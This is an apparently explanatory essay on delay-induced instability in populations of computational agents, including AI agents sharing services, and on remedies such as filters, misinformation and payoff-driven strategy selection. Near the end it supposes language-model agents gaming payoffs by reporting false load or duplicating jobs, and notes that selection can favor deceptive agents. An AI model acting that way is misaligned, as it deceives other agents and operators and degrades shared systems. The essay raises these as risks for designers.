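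If the agents in the standard example all have a delay of 5 and filter what they learn about f, the stability test requires the filter's time constant (roughly the period it averages over) to be at least 10 time units. A delay of 10 requires about 19. The filter does not move the fixed point and needs no diversity, but it makes the agents slow to notice a real change in the payoffs. Agents could achieve much the same by reconsidering their resource every 9 time units instead of every time unit. Both remedies have to suit the delay and the slope k, so a setting that works today may fail if the network slows down.

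A long memory does not guarantee stability either if agents react strongly enough. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) analyzes a population that learns from the past costs of two resources and gives older outcomes less weight. The population can lose its stable equilibrium at any discount rate.

Local controllers solve a different problem. *Local Controls for Large Assemblies of Nonlinear Elements*, by Youssefmir and Huberman, studies rows of physical elements, such as tiny motors, that affect their neighbors and would behave chaotically if left alone. Each element has a controller that adjusts one of its parameters, but only when the element is already close to the desired state. The controllers need synchronized clocks and knowledge of how an element behaves near the desired state, but not a full model of the system.

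Success depended sharply on how strongly the elements affected one another. At a coupling strength of 0.205, the whole row typically reached the desired state within about 10,000 steps. At 0.208, it did not reach that state within 200,000 steps in any of the 50 trials, because elements still uncontrolled disturbed their neighbors faster than the controllers could capture them. This kind of local control does not apply directly to a computational ecosystem, where every agent affects every other through f and an individual agent has no resting state to aim for, since agents keep changing resources even when f is constant.

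Youssefmir and Huberman also explain why they avoided a central controller for these elements. If a disturbance knocks one element out of place, a controller that steers them all together may have to reset the whole system. Its information about distant elements also arrives late, which can make the controller unstable.

If the delay and the payoffs are known and change little, a filter or a set of transaction costs is probably the better choice, since neither relies on a mix that can drift. The reward mechanism is better when the designer doesn't know which settings will work, or when the right settings change. The available strategies must include a stable mix, but the agents find that mix themselves and can look for another when conditions change. The mechanism has also worked outside Hogg and Huberman's example. In *Controlling chaos in a manufacturing system with two machines and two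 part-types*, Ushio and Motonaka (1997) simulated a factory model that became chaotic after its cycles had repeatedly doubled in length, and the reward mechanism stabilized its optimal state.

A designer can also combine the approaches. A filter is a strategy in Hogg and Huberman's sense, because it is a rule for turning past information into a choice of resource. Agents could choose among filters of different lengths, with rewards determining how many agents use each one. The mix would still drift once f was steady, but the drift would be much less likely to cause a burst if every available filter was long enough to stabilize the population by itself.

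## Using the result for populations of AI agents

AI agents often have to choose among shared services, such as model servers, search engines and databases. If they choose independently, using delayed information, they form a computational ecosystem in Hogg and Huberman's sense, and the reward mechanism from *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* may stabilize them too. Its success depends on five things a designer can measure.

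| What to measure | How to measure it | What the mechanism needs |
|---|---|---|
| Age of information | Time the gap between a load reading and the choice based on it, including the agent's reasoning time. Divide by the average interval between one agent's decisions. | At least one mix of the available strategies that passes the stability test at these ages |
| Sharpness of response (k) | Change the reported load by a few percentage points and count how many agents choose differently. | The lower the better; below 1, no delay can destabilize the population |
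| Real variety | Give all the agents the same report at the same moment and compare what they do. | Strategies that differ in behavior, not just in name |
| Credit | Record which strategy produced each decision and what that decision earned. | Payoffs that reflect the strategy, not the difficulty of the job |
| Switching rate (γ) | Count how often agents reconsider their strategy. | Slow enough for payoffs to arrive first, fast enough to end a burst of instability in a tolerable time |

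### Two services and an old load report

Suppose 1,000 AI agents send jobs to service A or service B. The services are equally good, and each slows down as its load grows. Each agent chooses again every 20 seconds on average. The load report is 20 seconds old when an agent reads it, and the agent then reasons for 10 seconds before sending the job, so it acts on information that is 30 seconds old.

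The designer tests the agents offline. When the report shows an even split, half of them choose A. When it shows 55% of the load on A, 35% choose A. A five-point change in the report moves their choices by fifteen points, so k is 3. The critical delay is then 0.68 decision intervals, or 13.5 seconds. The agents' information is more than twice that old, so the load will swing back and forth between the services. Cutting out the reasoning time would not be enough to stop the swings, but having each agent choose only every 45 seconds would.

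This calculation assumes that agents decide at random times, but software often runs on a schedule. If all 1,000 agents chose at the same time, each using the load from the previous round, any k above 1 would make the population unstable.

*Efficiency through disinformation* analyzes a similar case, inspired by computers competing for network servers, and traces the oscillations to outdated data. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) propose deliberately giving the agents some misinformation. In the example, an agent that receives a random load figure no longer reacts to the true load. Sending random figures to slightly more than 40% of the agents would lower k enough to stop the oscillations.

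To use the reward mechanism instead, the designer gives the agents several strategies to choose from. An agent might use the latest report, use the report from two minutes ago, or have ordinary code query both services just before it sends the job. About every ten minutes, each agent checks how fast other agents' jobs have finished and copies the strategy of one of those agents, favoring those whose jobs finished faster. When k is 3, the population is stable once a third of the agents query the services directly, however old the others' information is.

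Crediting the strategies correctly is harder. Random differences in job difficulty only add noise, but if the agents that query the services also tend to get the hardest jobs, their strategy will look slow and fewer agents will use it.

Querying also reduces an agent's payoff, and it brings no advantage once the load is steady. If the reduction is 1%, selection will shrink the share of agents that query from a half to a third after each agent has reconsidered its strategy about 70 times. At one reconsideration every ten minutes, that takes about twelve hours, after which the swings can return. The designer can prevent this by reserving a minimum share of agents for querying or by paying for the queries separately.

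### Late information and sharp reactions

Four studies from 2026 test parts of this reasoning on learning agents or language models. None tests the 1991 mechanism, because their simulated agents do not copy one another's strategies in proportion to payoff.

Itkin's *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to Hogg and Huberman's diagnosis. Itkin simulated 240 agents that gain from "radical" behavior but risk punishment by an institution that reacts to how radical the population was some time ago. Fixed-policy agents ignored the institution's alarm level, while reactive agents responded to the delayed alarm without any memory of the past. Learning agents used Q-learning, keeping running estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and counted a run as unstable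 if the radical share rose above 40% in its second half.

| Delay in steps | Unstable runs, fixed-policy agents | Unstable runs, reactive agents | Unstable runs, learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin calls these runs "runaway", but the swings stayed bounded. The pattern is what one would expect from the stability test. Fixed-policy agents cannot overshoot, much like Hogg and Huberman's strongly biased agents. Learning agents average over many past punishments, which works somewhat like a filter. Making the institution's response more abrupt also raised the share of unstable runs among learning agents, from 16% to 64% at a delay of 15.

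But every population contained only one type of agent. The experiment therefore supports the explanation of the instability, but it does not show that mixing types would stop it or that rewards would lead agents to a good mixture.

Itkin also analyzed an equation in which behavior spreads according to its payoff, as strategies do under the reward mechanism, but punishment is delayed. Beyond a critical delay, selection itself makes the population oscillate. This matters for Hogg and Huberman's remedy because their equations assume that agents choose strategies using current payoffs.

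There is little danger that late payoffs will cause oscillations if agents switch strategies slowly. In the standard example with only two strategies, each strongly biased towards one resource, Itkin's formula gives a critical delay of about 13 switching intervals. If agents reconsider their strategies every ten minutes, payoffs would have to arrive more than two hours late to cause oscillations. Late payoffs cannot start this kind of oscillation among strategies that differ only in delay, because those strategies all earn the same when the system is at rest.

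### Different models may not behave differently

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, the model forecast demand from recent figures, and the agent tended either to follow the forecast or to go against it. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, populations that had both different models and learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. When there was room for more than half, they cut overload to nearly zero.

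The simplest population was unusual, which may be why the result under scarcity seems to contradict Hogg and Huberman. Each of its agents requested access at random and independently, with a probability already set to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Because these agents ignore all reports, delays can't destabilize them. However, somebody has to know the right probability and reset it whenever the capacity or the population changes. Even with the right probability, seven agents sharing a resource with room for two overload it in 32% of rounds.

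A comparison between populations that learn is more relevant to the 1991 claim. Under scarcity, identical models that learned did worst, and different models that learned did better. Johnson explains that a block of agents acting together adds to the variance of demand in proportion to the square of its size. One block of seven adds 49, while two opposing blocks of three and a single agent add 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Seven independent agents add 7, which is why the agents that flipped coins did so well.

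In Johnson's experiment, diversity helped a learning population when the resource was scarce. But the agents learned by making small random changes to their own behavior, so the experiment cannot show whether rewards would produce the right kind of diversity. Johnson also did not vary the age of the agents' information, so the experiment cannot show whether that diversity would overcome a delay.

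Larger models do not necessarily do better. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave commercial language models a similar game and told them the capacity. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents choosing by coin flip. Other conditions differed between these runs, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

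Their results also show that neither a contrarian prompt nor a high diversity score guarantees that agents will behave differently from one another. In games where three agents shared a resource with room for only one, agents who were all prompted to be contrarian overloaded it in 70% of rounds. Three "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds, yet scored 2.98 out of a possible 3 on a measure of diversity based on correlations between the agents' choices. The optimists requested access about nine times in ten, and the score reflected only the small, unrelated variations around that rate. A designer should therefore compare how often agents make each choice and how they respond to a changed report, as well as measuring the correlations between their choices.

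Mori and Johnson also tried reversing 15% of the agents' final decisions at random, and found that this kept decisions more random than sampling the model's text at a temperature of 0.7. In the example with two services, reversing 15% of decisions would lower k from 3 to 2.1 and raise the critical delay from 13.5 to 22 seconds, which is still less than the information's age of 30 seconds.

Buying models from several companies may not provide the missing variety either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining behavior was more alike among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference to how alike it was. Averaging over even a very large group of these models would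 remove only about half of its variance.

Similar behavior was not harmful in itself. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true value more closely as language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, even when all the traders read the same neutral commentary. But when every trader read commentary claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

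A mix of delays would not have helped much here, because the commentary made the same false claim in every round. The traders needed strategies that gave the commentary different weights. Each market used only one model family and offered no such strategies, so the result is not evidence against reward-driven diversity. It does show that the reward mechanism cannot help unless at least one available strategy avoids the shared error.

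The payoff must also expose that error. If most traders are misled, the price can stay wrong for a long time, and a trader who correctly buys an underpriced asset may show no profit. Rewards based on current prices could then spread the mistake.

### When payoff rewards the wrong behavior

Instability and selection pressure are recognized risks in large populations of AI agents. Feedback among fast, adaptive agents can produce cycles or chaos, and competition can favor agents that are aggressive or deceptive. Hogg and Huberman use selection to control instability. This is safe only if the most rewarded behavior is also behavior the designer wants.

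Johnson's game shows how much the choice of payoff matters. When the resource is overloaded, agents that held back gain a point and agents that requested access lose one. When the resource had room for only one agent, a population that could form groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round, so most of these wins must have come from holding back, although Johnson presents the result as individual success amid collective failure. If the other agents had copied the winners, overload would probably have become less frequent, at least at first.

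If the designer instead rewards agents for the access they obtain, holding back never earns anything. Selection then favors the agents that make the most requests, until all of them request access in every round and none gets it. Three of the 154 agents that Mori and Johnson studied requested access in every round and never got it. Because the copying rule is the same in both cases, the payoff determines whether restraint or overload spreads.

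Even the better payoff does not minimize overloads. For seven agents that choose independently and have room for one, requesting and holding back score equally when each agent requests access 18% of the time. The resource is then overloaded in 37% of rounds, compared with 26% if each agent requests access with probability 1/7, so that average demand equals capacity. A designer who cares mainly about overload would have to increase the penalty for it.

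Another difficulty is that language-model agents can invent new strategies, whereas Hogg and Huberman's agents chose from a list the designer supplied. An agent might send every job to both services and keep the faster answer, or report a false load to drive others away. Either trick could raise the agent's payoff while slowing everyone else down, and the reward mechanism would spread it to other agents.

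Letting agents copy only approved strategies, and charging them for the load they impose on others, would reduce this risk. The designer should also repeat the measurements whenever a provider updates the model, because one update can change how sharply agents respond in thousands of cases on the same day.
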